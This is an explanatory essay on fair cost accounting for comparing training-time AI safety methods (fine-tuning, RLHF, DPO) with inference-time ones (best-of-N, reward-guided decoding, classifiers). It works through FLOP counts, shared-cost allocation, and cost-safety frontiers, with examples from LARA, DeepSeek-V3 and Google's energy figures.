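# Fair Cost Accounting for Training-Time and Inference-Time AI Safety Methods

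## Training-time and inference-time safety methods

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that a developer sets by training the model on text and then normally leaves fixed. The first and largest round of training, called pretraining, enables the model to continue almost any kind of text, including harmful text. Developers therefore apply safety methods, which aim to make the model decline harmful requests while still answering ordinary ones.

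A training-time safety method changes a model's weights before anyone uses the model. An inference-time method leaves the weights alone and adds work during inference, which means running the finished model. *DNAlign* (2026), a paper on safety training, divides the field in the same way and describes the inference-time group as "a lighter alternative". Other papers go further and report that an inference-time method matches or beats fine-tuning at lower cost. Whether that is true depends on which costs one counts, over how many uses, and at what level of safety.

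### How each method works

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest training-time method. A developer collects prompts paired with good answers, including refusals of harmful prompts, and trains the model further to predict those answers token by token.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model gives each answer a score r. Under the standard assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, people prefer answer A to answer B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function. The language model then writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely.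 Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, write the goal of this last stage as

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is a prompt, y an answer, π the model in training and π_ref the model as it stood before this stage. The KL term measures how far π has moved from π_ref, and β sets the penalty for moving. The penalty preserves the quality of the language and discourages answers that merely exploit flaws in the reward model. A variant called Safe RLHF trains a separate harm scorer, a model that scores how harmful an answer is, and requires the average harm score to stay below a limit.

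Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same human comparisons but needs neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the derivation. The model that best meets the RLHF goal has a known form: it is π_ref with each answer's probability reweighted by exp(r/β). Solving that equation for r expresses the reward through the ratio π/π_ref, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The extra term cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so the developer can train directly on the loss

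−log σ( β · log[π(y_c)/π_ref(y_c)] − β · log[π(y_r)/π_ref(y_r)] )

where y_c is the answer people chose and y_r the one they rejected. Lambert considers DPO simpler to run, and puts its results "a hair behind" those of reinforcement learning.

Best-of-N is an inference-time method. The model writes N answers to one prompt, a verifier scores each one, and the user receives the highest-scoring answer. A verifier is any model or probe that scores or checks an output. In best-of-N, it is usually the kind of reward model used in RLHF.

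Reward-guided decoding steers a single answer as it is generated. At each step, it rates every candidate token by log π_ref(token) + w · r(text so far), where w sets the influence of the reward, and draws the next token according to these ratings. The scorer can be very small. In *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a scorer with 4 million parameters to steer models with 3 to 8 billion, and on average got better results when they did not intervene on about half of the tokens.

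A safety classifier is a separate model that reads the prompt, the answer or both and labels the text safe or unsafe, so that the system can block unsafe exchanges. *Safety Context Injection* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that reads only the prompt and either returns a refusal or puts a short risk report in front of the prompt for the main model to take into account. An activation probe serves a similar purpose but is much simpler, because it doesn't need a second model to read the text. It is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum, that checks the main model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing text, for signs of harmful content.

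### Counting the computation

Computation is usually measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, such as a single addition or multiplication. Running a model takes about 2 FLOPs per parameter per token, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about 6. *Estimation*, a methods page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, explains that training needs the same forward pass through the model plus a backward pass, which works out how to change each weight and takes about twice as many FLOPs as the forward pass.

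For a model with 8 billion parameters, an exchange with a 100-token prompt and a 400-token answer totals 500 tokens and takes 2 × 8 billion × 500, or 8 × 10¹² FLOPs. Fine-tuning the same model on 20,000 examples of 500 tokens each, with three passes through the set, processes 30 million tokens. That takes 6 × 8 billion × 30 million, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, as much as 180,000 such exchanges.

The fine-tuning run costs only about five dollars at the price of training computation used in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026). That price assumes an Nvidia A100 chip that rents for $1.50 an hour and runs at 40% of its peak of 3.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second, so a dollar buys about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs. If training is expensive, the expense must come mostly from larger models, data, and trial runs. Lambert estimates that developing a training recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times the computation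 of the final few runs. The price per FLOP does not apply to everyday use, because chips generally run less efficiently when generating text than when training.

Both rules are approximations. The rule for running a model leaves out part of the computation in attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) gives the fuller count of operations per token as 2N + 2 × layers × context length × attention width, where N is the number of parameters. For an 8-billion-parameter model with 32 layers and an attention width of 4,096, the second term adds less than 1% at 500 tokens of context, but at 100,000 tokens it is larger than the first. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so N counts only those. For training, *Hugging Carbon* (2026) reports that the multiplier typically falls between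 5 and 8, and uses 6 as its baseline.

Reinforcement learning needs a larger correction because the model must generate the answers it learns from. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 2 FLOPs per parameter per generated token for generating the answers, 2 for running the reference model over them, and 6 for the usual training computation. The total is about 10, excluding any reward model. With eight answers of 400 tokens to each of 20,000 prompts, the 8-billion-parameter model would need about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, three to four times as many as the supervised run.

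At full scale the gap was wider. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, took 4.9 petaflop/s-days for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for RLHF (one petaflop/s-day is 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs). Pretraining the underlying model, GPT-3, had taken 3,640. The two later stages together used less than 2% as much compute as pretraining, so when a paper mentions the compute needed for "retraining" without naming the stage, the amount is unclear.

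### When the work happens and when the cost falls

Training-time and inference-time methods differ in when the safety work happens. Either kind can have both fixed costs, which a developer pays once regardless of usage, and per-use costs, which recur with every query.

| Method | Work before release | Added work at each use |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Collect answers, train the model | None directly |
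| RLHF | Collect comparisons, train a reward model, then generate, score and train | None directly, but answers tend to grow longer |
| DPO | Collect comparisons, train the model | None directly, but answers can grow longer |
| Best-of-N | Train a verifier | Generate N answers instead of one, score all N |
| Reward-guided decoding | Train a reward or guidance model | Score candidate tokens during generation |
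| Safety classifier | Train the classifier | Read the prompt, the answer or both |
| Activation probe | Train the probe on labeled examples | A small calculation on the model's activations |

The entries about longer answers rely on Lambert, who attributes the effect to data labelers: on average they prefer longer answers, and training passes that preference on to the model. Each extra token then requires another 2 FLOPs per parameter for as long as the model is in service. So a method applied only during training can still increase the compute needed for each use.

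Conversely, a developer can run the generate-and-score procedure of best-of-N entirely before release. In rejection sampling, which Lambert describes as one of the most widely used methods of preference training, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and the developer fine-tunes it on those that a reward model ranks highest. The procedure is nearly the same as in best-of-N, but the developer runs it on a fixed set of prompts, and users don't wait for it.

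Inference-time methods have fixed costs because somebody must train the verifier. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) says best-of-N "needs no extra training", which is true only if a reward model already exists. Chittepu and colleagues had to train a reward model and a harm scorer. They used two A100 chips, the same hardware they used for SafeDPO, a safety version of DPO and one of their training-time baselines. Before the method could be used, they also generated 40,000 answers, 20 for each of 2,000 prompts, to set a single number, the weight of harm against helpfulness.

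Other examples are milder. *PITA* (Bobbili, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) replaces the reward model with a small guidance model, which still has to be trained. Zhu and colleagues call their method "training-free", and the rule that decides when to intervene needs no training, but the supervisor it controls had already been trained in earlier work. A 4-million-parameter supervisor takes little compute compared with an 8-billion-parameter model, so omitting its training may be harmless there, but omitting the training of a 7-billion-parameter verifier would not be. If the developer needs the verifier anyway, it can be a shared cost, since *RewardBench 2* (2025) notes that reward models serve rejection sampling, reinforcement learning and best-of-N.

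### The argument from the expense of retraining

Papers that propose inference-time methods tend to justify them by citing the expense of training-time methods. Zhu and colleagues offer safety "without the prohibitive cost of full-scale retraining". Bobbili and colleagues call fine-tuning "computationally expensive and complex". *Safety Game*, a 2026 conference paper, describes training methods as "costly and inflexible, requiring retraining whenever new requirements arise". Chittepu and colleagues likewise point out that a developer may have to repeat the work for new applications, user populations or safety requirements.

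These statements conflate the size of one training run with the number of runs. Repeating a five-dollar run every week is still cheap, while a single run on a very large model may be expensive. *Safety Game* also gives a reason that has little to do with cost, which is that many organizations reach a model only through a paid interface and cannot change its weights. An inference-time method may be their only option, so the cost claim matters to organizations that could use either kind of method.

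Not everyone has been willing to make the comparison. *Human-Instruction-Free LLM Self-Alignment with Limited Samples* (2024) reported results for both kinds of method on a safety dataset but called them "not directly comparable", because they differ in inference time and in the computing resources they need. To get from the expense of retraining to the conclusion that an inference-time method is cheaper, one needs four premises:

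1. The inference-time method reaches the same safety and usefulness as the training-time method.
2. It avoids the cost of training.
3. Its cost per use is small.
4. There are too few uses for that cost to add up to more than the cost of training.

The sections that follow test each premise. None of them is safe to assume, as a first look at the evidence suggests.

Chittepu and colleagues found mixed results when comparing the safety and usefulness of inference-time and training-time methods. When separate scoring models judged the answers, best-of-N, an inference-time method, was more helpful than SafeDPO, a training-time method, and about as harmless. Safe RLHF, another training-time method, had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness of all the methods they tried.

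Whether an inference-time method avoids the cost of training depends largely on what the budget includes. Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) report in *Adaptive Blockwise Search* that their search method beats both best-of-N and fine-tuning under "an identical computational budget", but that budget counts only the samples or tokens the search generates. This allows a fair comparison with best-of-N but not with fine-tuning, because it leaves out fine-tuning's main cost. It also leaves out the cost of training the reward models that guide the search.

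The overhead an inference-time method adds to each use has to be measured, and for some methods it is large. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026), an inference-time defense, makes answers 4.6 to 6.6 times slower in its default setting. With one 8-billion-parameter model, the average wait rose from 3.3 to 16.9 seconds. The paper reports a slowdown in the same range for filtering with LlamaGuard, a widely used safety classifier. These figures measure delay, which may not grow in proportion to computation. Best-of-N also adds a lot of computation. In the earlier example, best-of-16 would process the prompt once and write 16 answers, using 6,500 tokens instead of 500. That is 13 times the work, not counting the verifier's scoring.

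Whether this additional compute matters depends on how often the model is used. Leaving aside the verifier, the data and the trial runs, the additional sampling in best-of-16 would use more compute than the whole fine-tuning run after 15,000 questions. A research experiment may never reach that number; for example, Chittepu and colleagues evaluated their methods on 1,024 prompts. A popular service reaches it almost immediately. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* cites a statement by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that the company was generating about 100 billion tokens a day. The figure is old, but even at that rate, with 400-token answers, the company would answer 15,000 questions in about five seconds.

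## Which costs belong in the comparison

Whether an inference-time method avoids training costs depends partly on whether the developer has already paid for the verifier. Cost accounting, which measures what an organization's activities and products cost, has terms for such cases.

FASAB's *Statement of Federal Financial Accounting Standards 4* (1995), the cost accounting standard for US government agencies, states that "a particular cost measurement has meaning only when considering its purpose". An agency setting a fee needs a different figure from one deciding whether to do a job itself or hire a contractor. Five concepts cover most of what a comparison of safety methods needs.

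| Concept | Meaning | Example from safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Incremental cost | What one further action adds to total cost | Switching on best-of-N for an existing service adds the extra answers and their scoring |
| Full cost | Everything an output uses, directly or indirectly, including help from other departments | The full cost of a fine-tuned model includes its failed trial runs |
| Shared cost | One outlay that serves several outputs | One reward model serves both RLHF and best-of-N |
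| Sunk cost | Past spending that no present choice can recover | Last year's bill for human comparisons |
| Opportunity cost | The value of the best alternative use of a resource | Chips that write 20 answers for one user could have served other users |

Full cost is often the wrong figure for choosing between alternatives. *Managerial Cost Accounting* (2025), part of the US Department of Defense's financial rules, uses the term "relevant costs" for the items a particular decision needs, such as expected costs that differ between the options. Costs that are the same under both options, including sunk costs, cannot affect the choice and can be left out.

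A fixed cost is sunk only once it has been paid. The cost of training a reward model, for example, matters to a laboratory that has not yet trained one, but a laboratory that already has one has spent the money whichever method it picks. Two laboratories can therefore compare the same two methods correctly and reach opposite conclusions because only one of them already has a reward model.

Opportunity costs count too. A laboratory that owns its chips pays no rent for them, but it can't use them for other work while they are scoring answers. The market rent for similar chips is a reasonable estimate of what the laboratory gives up, if it could have rented its chips out or would have had to rent others in their place.

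### Dividing a shared cost

Shared costs cause the most trouble, and economists met the problem long ago in the regulation of railroads and telephone companies. A railroad's passenger cars clearly belong to its passenger service, but many kinds of freight use the same track. US regulators wanted each service to pay its own way, so they had to charge each one for part of the track. Braeutigam (1979), in *An Analysis of Fully Distributed Cost Pricing in Regulated Industries*, wrote the charge to service i as

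C_i + f_i · F

where C_i is the cost that belongs to that service alone, F is the shared cost, and the fractions f_i add up to 1. Regulators had set the fractions in several ways: by each service's output (ton-miles, for example), by its own attributable cost C_i, or by its revenue. Braeutigam regarded any such rule as arbitrary, because nothing about a shared cost identifies it with one service rather than another.

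When several methods share a reward model, the electricity for running it rises with the number of answers it scores, so a laboratory can trace that cost to whichever method requested the scores. The cost of training the model is the same however many answers it scores, so the laboratory can't attribute any part of it to a particular method. FASAB tells agencies to trace costs directly where they can, then assign them by cause and effect, and allocate only what remains. Following this order reduces the part of the total that is divided arbitrarily, but that part still includes the cost of training the reward model.

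The rule for dividing a shared cost can decide which method looks cheaper. Suppose a reward model costs $900 to train and serves two projects. The first is an RLHF run that costs $300 excluding the reward model and has it score 160,000 answers. The second is a best-of-20 service that costs $100 excluding the reward model and has it score 800,000 answers, 20 for each of 40,000 queries. If the projects split the $900 equally, RLHF costs $750 in total and best-of-20 costs $550. If they split it by the number of answers scored, RLHF costs $450 and best-of-20 costs $850.

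| Rule for dividing the $900 | Total charged to RLHF | Total charged to best-of-20 |
|---|---|---|
| By answers scored | $300 + $150 = $450 | $100 + $750 = $850 |
| By attributable cost | $300 + $675 = $975 | $100 + $225 = $325 |
| In equal shares | $300 + $450 = $750 | $100 + $450 = $550 |

RLHF is the cheaper method in the first row and costs three times as much as best-of-20 in the second, although the laboratory spends $1,300 in every case. (The revenue rule doesn't apply, since safety methods don't usually earn revenue of their own.)

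Accountants have argued over whether any rule could avoid this. Callen (1977) reports the accounting scholar Arthur Thomas's view that cost allocations are "incorrigible", meaning that no fact about the world could confirm or refute them. Callen replied with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing the cost of a shared resource. Each user's share is the cost added when that user arrives, averaged over all possible orders of arrival. For the reward model, whichever project comes first adds $900 and the other adds nothing, so each pays $450.

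In the published version of the argument, Callen maintains that the results are not arbitrary if the people who use the accounts accept three axioms, which they may not. The Shapley value also depends on what counts as one user. If the laboratory listed its chat service and its programming interface as separate users of best-of-20, there would be three users paying $300 each, and best-of-20's share of the $900 would be $600, even though the method had not changed.

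Many decisions don't require dividing the shared cost. A laboratory that has neither method and wants only one must pay the full $900 for the reward model either way, so RLHF costs $1,200, best-of-20 costs $1,000, and the difference is $200 under any division rule. If the laboratory already has the reward model from an RLHF run, adding best-of-20 costs $100. If it is choosing between both methods and neither, both together cost $1,300. The shared cost must be divided when someone wants a single figure for one method by itself, for example to charge a department's budget or to report in a paper.

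### Fine-tuning against best-of-20 in LARA

Chittepu and colleagues' study of Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA) makes a good test, because it compares one inference-time method with two training-time methods that need different things. Chittepu and colleagues worked with two models of about 3 billion parameters, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, and first gave both of them ordinary supervised fine-tuning. They trained the reward model and harm scorer on BeaverTails, a public dataset in which people compared answers for helpfulness and for harmfulness. LARA ranks candidate answers by

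r(x, y) − λ · c(x, y)

where r is the reward, c the harm score and λ the weight on harm. For best-of-N, the authors set N to 20.

The new part of LARA is the way it sets λ. The developer chooses a limit τ on the average harm score, and then finds the λ that minimizes

g(λ) = E_x[ β · log E_y exp( (r(x, y) − λ · c(x, y)) / β ) ] + λ · τ

where the model before alignment writes the answers y. The slope of g at any λ is τ minus the average harm score that the model would have if each answer's probability were reweighted by exp((r − λc)/β). At the minimum the slope is zero, so the average harm score sits exactly at the limit. (If the model meets the limit without help, λ is zero.) Because g is convex, a simple search finds the minimum. The authors estimated g from their 40,000 calibration answers, 20 to a prompt, repeated the search on 10,000 random resamplings of that data, and took a cautiously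 high value of λ. All the resampling took about two minutes.

On Llama, Safe-RLHF scored best whether the judge was a pair of 7-billion-parameter scoring models or OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Best-of-20 scored higher than SafeDPO on helpfulness with the scoring models, but about the same with GPT-4o-mini. The Qwen test used only 256 prompts, compared with 1,024 for Llama.

The paper concludes by contrasting the calibration of λ, which needs a small set of prompts and a fast search, with "the substantial cost of finetuning-based alignment". This compares one of LARA's smallest costs with the whole cost of finetuning. With prompts of 100 tokens, answers of 400, and scorers as large as the model, generating and scoring the 40,000 calibration answers takes about 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs. That computation costs about a dollar at the training price used earlier, and perhaps a few dollars in practice.

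| Item | LARA with best-of-20 | Safe-RLHF | SafeDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial supervised fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human preference data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training a reward model and a harm scorer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Calibration on 40,000 answers | Yes | No | No |
| Safety training of the main model | No | Reinforcement learning | Preference training |
| Answers generated per query | 20 | 1 | 1 |
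| Answers scored per query | 20, by two scorers | None | None |

The first two rows are the same for all three methods, or nearly so, and drop out. For the rest, let S be the cost of training the two scorers, K the cost of calibration, L the cost of Safe-RLHF's reinforcement learning and P the cost of SafeDPO's preference training. Let a be the cost of one ordinary answer, and e the extra cost per query of writing 19 more answers and scoring all 20. Over Q queries, the totals are

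LARA: S + K + Q · (a + e)

Safe-RLHF: S + L + Q · a

SafeDPO: P + Q · a

if all three methods produce answers of similar length. Subtracting gives

LARA − Safe-RLHF = K − L + Q · e

LARA − SafeDPO = S + K − P + Q · e

S cancels in the comparison with Safe-RLHF, because that method needs the same two scorers for its reinforcement learning, so it would be unfair to count them against LARA. LARA probably starts with an advantage, since reinforcement learning should cost far more than one small calibration, but each query reduces that advantage until the two totals are equal at the break-even volume. Safe-RLHF no longer needs its scorers after release, whereas best-of-20 has to run both on every query.

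S stays in the comparison with SafeDPO because SafeDPO needs no scorer, so the size of S relative to P matters. Chittepu and colleagues used four chips for Safe-RLHF, twice as many as for SafeDPO or the scorers, but they don't report running times, so we can't calculate costs from their hardware. We can make a rough estimate with the counting rules for FLOPs. Training two scorers takes about 12 FLOPs per parameter per token, and SafeDPO takes 8, including 2 for running the reference model.

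If the scorers are as large as the main model and make the same number of passes through the same comparisons, training them takes about one and a half times the computation of SafeDPO. LARA would then have used more computation before answering any queries, and every query would widen the gap, so it would never break even. Training scorers less than about two-thirds the size of the main model would take less computation than SafeDPO, so LARA could start with a lower total. A developer could also avoid training by downloading the 7-billion-parameter scorers that served as judges in the study, which are public, but larger scorers take more computation to run on 20 answers per query.

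Per-query compute soon exceeds the compute used for calibration. With the same token counts as before, the model processes 8,100 tokens per query instead of 500, which is 16 times the work before any scoring. Calibration takes 40,000 answers, and the service generates that many for just 2,000 queries. An operator can't simply sample fewer answers to save money, because the paper warns that N should be at least as large as the number of answers per prompt in the calibration. With a smaller N, the chosen λ would weigh harm too heavily. An operator who wanted best-of-5 would have to calibrate again, and might get worse answers.

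The paper's contrast is right when a developer already runs LARA and wants a stricter limit on harm. The scorers are already in place and the scored answers are saved, so finding a new λ takes minutes, whereas Safe-RLHF would have to train again. In the paper's test on Llama, which lowered τ in steps, a limit of −3 required no weight on harm, −4 required a λ of about 0.6, and −4.5 required about 17. At −5 no λ was large enough, because best-of-20 can only choose among the 20 answers the model generates. Changing λ therefore works only within a range, and a developer who needs to go beyond it has to generate more answers or change the model.

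The comparison also omits the training-time cost of finding hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). It used settings that the inventors of Safe-RLHF and SafeDPO had already published, so L and P cover only the runs that used them. That is appropriate for a developer who can copy the settings, but a developer with a different model and different data may need many trial runs.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the final training run

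When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its DeepSeek-V3 model, people argued publicly about the gap between the cost of the final training run and the cost of everything before it. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek, 2024) put the cost of the model's "full training" at $5.576 million. This figure is 2.788 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour) multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 per hour for the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip made for sale in China.

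| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the model to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Many readers took the total as the cost of creating such a model. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) of SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, called that reading wrong and compared it to mistaking one line in a product's parts list for the cost of the whole product. They estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware over the company's history, and that the capital cost of its servers was about $1.6 billion. The Interconnects newsletter article *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* estimates that the computation for pretraining experiments was two to four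 times the reported amount, which would cost roughly $11 million to $22 million at the same rental rate. It puts the cost of running the company for a year at closer to $500 million.

DeepSeek disclosed this in its report, which states that the figure covers only the official training and excludes earlier research and experiments "on architectures, algorithms, or data". Interconnects later added a note acknowledging this. The figure was accurate for what it covered but misleading when used to answer other questions.

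For an organization that already has the recipe and wants to run it once more, $5.6 million in chip rent is close to the incremental cost. An organization that has to discover its own recipe must also count the cost of its experiments. The billion-dollar figures are estimates of what it costs to build and equip a laboratory like DeepSeek, not to train this one model. Patel and colleagues say that DeepSeek shares its chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, and that the two use them for trading and serving models as well as for research and training. Any rule for assigning part of the servers' cost to DeepSeek-V3 would therefore be partly arbitrary. Adding the price of the servers to the $5.6 million would also count the hardware twice, because market rent already covers some of the cost of buying the chips.

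Developers usually do most of their safety training in post-training, which the table lists at $10,000, less than 0.2% of the total. Like the rest of the table, that figure covers only the final run, so it doesn't show that training-time safety costs almost nothing. It leaves out the cost of developing the R1 model from which DeepSeek transferred reasoning ability during post-training. It also leaves out trial runs, which could matter even more. Interconnects mentions that the team behind Tülu 3, a set of openly published models, fine-tuned about 1,000 models before settling on a recipe. If DeepSeek had needed 1,000 runs the size of its last one, post-training would have cost $10 million, more than the reported cost of all its training. Trial runs are often smaller than the final one, and nobody outside the company knows how many there were, but the example shows that the cost of one run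 can understate the cost of developing a new method by a factor of hundreds.

### Google's energy per prompt

Per-use costs also depend on what is counted. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives two figures for the electricity used by a typical text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant, 0.10 and 0.24 watt-hours. The lower figure follows the common practice of counting only the AI chips while they are busy, and it uses data from the most efficient tenth of data centers to imitate a well-run benchmark. The higher figure covers the whole fleet and includes the ordinary processors and memory that support the AI chips, machines kept idle in case of a surge or a breakdown, and overhead such as cooling.

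| Watt-hours per median prompt, May 2025 | Most efficient data centers | Whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Host processors and memory | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Idle machines | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Cooling and other overhead | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Sum | 0.17 | 0.24 |

The 2.4-fold difference comes partly from the wider boundary and partly from the choice of data centers. The size of each part depends on the order of the calculation. Adding the missing components first raises the figure from 0.10 to 0.17, and moving to the whole fleet then adds another 0.07. Moving to the whole fleet first adds only 0.04, and the missing components then add 0.10. Because the two changes interact, there is no single correct way to split the gap between them, just as there is no single correct way to split the training cost of a reward model.

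Other published figures differ by more. Elsworth and colleagues cite two sets of measurements of energy per prompt for the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which differ by a factor of about six. They also cite Sam Altman's statement that an average ChatGPT prompt uses 0.34 watt-hours. Altman did not explain what the figure included, so they consider it impossible to compare with others. ChatGPT could use more or less energy per prompt than Gemini, depending on what OpenAI counted.

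The wide boundary suits the running costs of inference-time safety methods well because it includes the supporting models that score, rank and classify text alongside the main model. Safety classifiers and best-of-N scorers would be among these. The boundary excludes training, outside networks and users' devices. A comparison that used only this boundary would count the cost of running best-of-20's two scorers but not the cost of training them, and it would omit the cost of fine-tuning.

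Another difficulty is that the figures describe the median prompt. Google ranks its models by their average energy per prompt and reports the average for the model that serves the middle prompt in that ranking. It chose the median because a few very demanding prompts can distort a mean, which is sensible for describing a typical user's prompt. But a service's total energy use is the number of prompts multiplied by the mean. If an operator used an energy-intensive safety method on only one prompt in 50, the median might not change at all, while the electricity bill could rise noticeably.

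### Stating what a figure leaves out

FASAB allows different cost boundaries, but it asks that reports prepared on different bases explain those bases and be reconcilable, so that readers can find the size of any difference and the reason for it. Google's two figures come close to this because readers can add up the components themselves. DeepSeek named what it left out but not the amounts. The LARA paper gives the training of the scorers and the size of the calibration set in its description of the experiments and the appendix, but omits them from the cost comparison in its conclusion.

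A fuller cost statement can be short. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026), which describes a biology project carried out with AI agents, gives a total cost of $7,703 and explains how to recalculate it at other prices. The largest item is 2,020 GPU-hours at an assumed price of $2 each, which the paper describes as close to the median market rate. The total covers only the hours when the chips were working, so it excludes the idle time that Google's wide boundary includes. It also leaves out some early training jobs that no central log recorded. Including them would raise the GPU-hours to an estimated 2,146, or about 6% more. A warm-up period for which the paper has no records of chip use is also excluded.

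Those missing jobs would add about $250, or 3% of the total. FASAB treats an omission as material if it would probably have changed the judgment of a reasonable person relying on the figures, and an extra 3% is unlikely to do that. By the same standard, leaving the two scorers out of a comparison between LARA and SafeDPO is material, because including them may change which method costs less.

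## Matching safety and usefulness before comparing cost

Even a complete cost statement can't show that one safety method is cheaper than another if the two differ in safety or usefulness, since doing nothing is always cheapest. The argument based on the expense of retraining therefore depends on its first premise, that the inference-time method makes a model as safe and leaves it as useful as the training-time method does.

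A researcher can make this comparison soundly in two ways. The first is to adjust both methods until they are equally safe and equally useful, and then compare costs. The second is to give both methods the same total budget and compare their safety and usefulness. The study of adaptive blockwise search described earlier attempted the second design but left training out of the budget.

Many published comparisons follow neither design and give one result per method. Suppose method A costs $100 and lets through 5% of harmful requests, while method B costs $60 and lets through 8%. These figures don't show which is better, because most methods have a setting that trades cost or usefulness for safety. Best-of-N has N, fine-tuning has the number of passes through the data, and a classifier has the score above which it blocks. At another setting, method B might reach 5% for $80, or it might never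 reach 5%. One result per method is decisive only if one method dominates the other, meaning it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Even then, the conclusion holds only for the settings tested.

### Drawing a cost-safety frontier

A fuller comparison runs each method at several settings and plots safety on the horizontal axis and total cost on the vertical axis. *Cost-effectiveness of different strategies for diagnosis of uncomplicated urinary tract infections* describes how health economists then list the options from cheapest to most expensive and delete any that another option dominates. They also delete any option that a mixture of two others would beat, which they call extended dominance. The remaining points form the efficiency frontier, whose slope is the extra cost of one more unit of effect.

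This graph shows both designs. The vertical gap between two methods' curves is the difference in cost at a given level of safety, and the horizontal gap is the difference in safety at a given cost. If the curves cross, one method is cheaper at low levels of safety and the other at high levels, so anyone who calls a method "cheaper" needs to specify the level.

Showing usefulness as well would need a third axis, so it is simpler to plot only the settings that keep usefulness above a stated minimum. Costs don't have to be in dollars. *Public health impact of catch-up vaccination or additional booster doses*, a study of a malaria vaccine, draws its frontier with doses per person in place of cost. Safety methods can be compared in FLOPs if the costs that FLOPs leave out, such as data and staff, are similar for every method. The safety scores also have to come from the same judge, since LARA scored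 higher than SafeDPO on helpfulness with one judge but not with the other.

### Average and incremental ratios

The incremental cost-effectiveness ratio expresses the slope between two options as a number:

(cost of B − cost of A) / (effect of B − effect of A)

where A is the next most effective option on the frontier below B. An average ratio compares B with doing nothing instead, which can be very misleading. Graves, McKinnon and colleagues (2005), in *Re-interpreting the data on the cost and effectiveness of population screening*, cite a well-known example from 1975. Testing a stool sample up to six times for signs of bowel cancer cost $2,451 per case found, on average. The sixth test found so few additional cases that each one cost $47 million.

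Graves and colleagues also rechecked an Australian study that had calculated only average ratios. A colonoscopy every ten years cost $44,438 per year of life gained, well below the study's cost-effectiveness limit of about $65,000. But if cancers stay detectable and curable for ten years, a barium X-ray every five years would save 53 more years of life than colonoscopy for $17 million less. This did not show up in the average ratio, which compared colonoscopy only with existing practice.

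The same thing can happen with safety methods. In this invented example, a service without a safeguard would give 1,000 harmful answers per million queries. The developer has already trained all the models, so the figures include only per-use costs.

| Method | Extra cost | Harmful answers prevented | Average cost per answer prevented | Incremental cost, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
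| Small classifier | $2,000 | 800 | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| Best-of-8 | $6,000 | 850 | $7.06 | $80.00 |
| Large classifier | $9,000 | 950 | $9.47 | $30.00 |

Suppose the laboratory is willing to pay up to $20 to prevent one harmful answer. It should use the small classifier, even though all three average ratios are below $20 and the large classifier is the safest method. The incremental ratios show why. Best-of-8 can be ruled out at any limit, although its average ratio is better than the large classifier's. For the same $6,000, the laboratory could send four-sevenths of its queries to the large classifier and the rest to the small one, which would prevent about 886 harmful answers, more than best-of-8 does. Of the two remaining methods, the large classifier costs $7,000 more than the small one and prevents 150 more harmful answers, or $46.67 for each additional one. That is above the $20 limit,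 but at a limit of $50 the laboratory should use the large classifier.

Extended dominance needs care here because an attacker who can resend a prompt until it reaches the small classifier will defeat the mixture more often than the average suggests. Mixing also works less well with training-time methods, because fine-tuning a model costs the same whether it answers all the queries or half of them.

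### Whose costs and whose harm

Health economists call the choice of whose costs to count the perspective of a study. Sittimart, Rattanavipapong and colleagues (2024), in *An overview of the perspectives used in health economic evaluations*, illustrate it with a vaccination at a clinic. The health service pays for the vaccine and staff, but a study from society's perspective would also count the patients' travel and lost working time. Sittimart and colleagues warn that the choice of perspective can change a study's conclusion.

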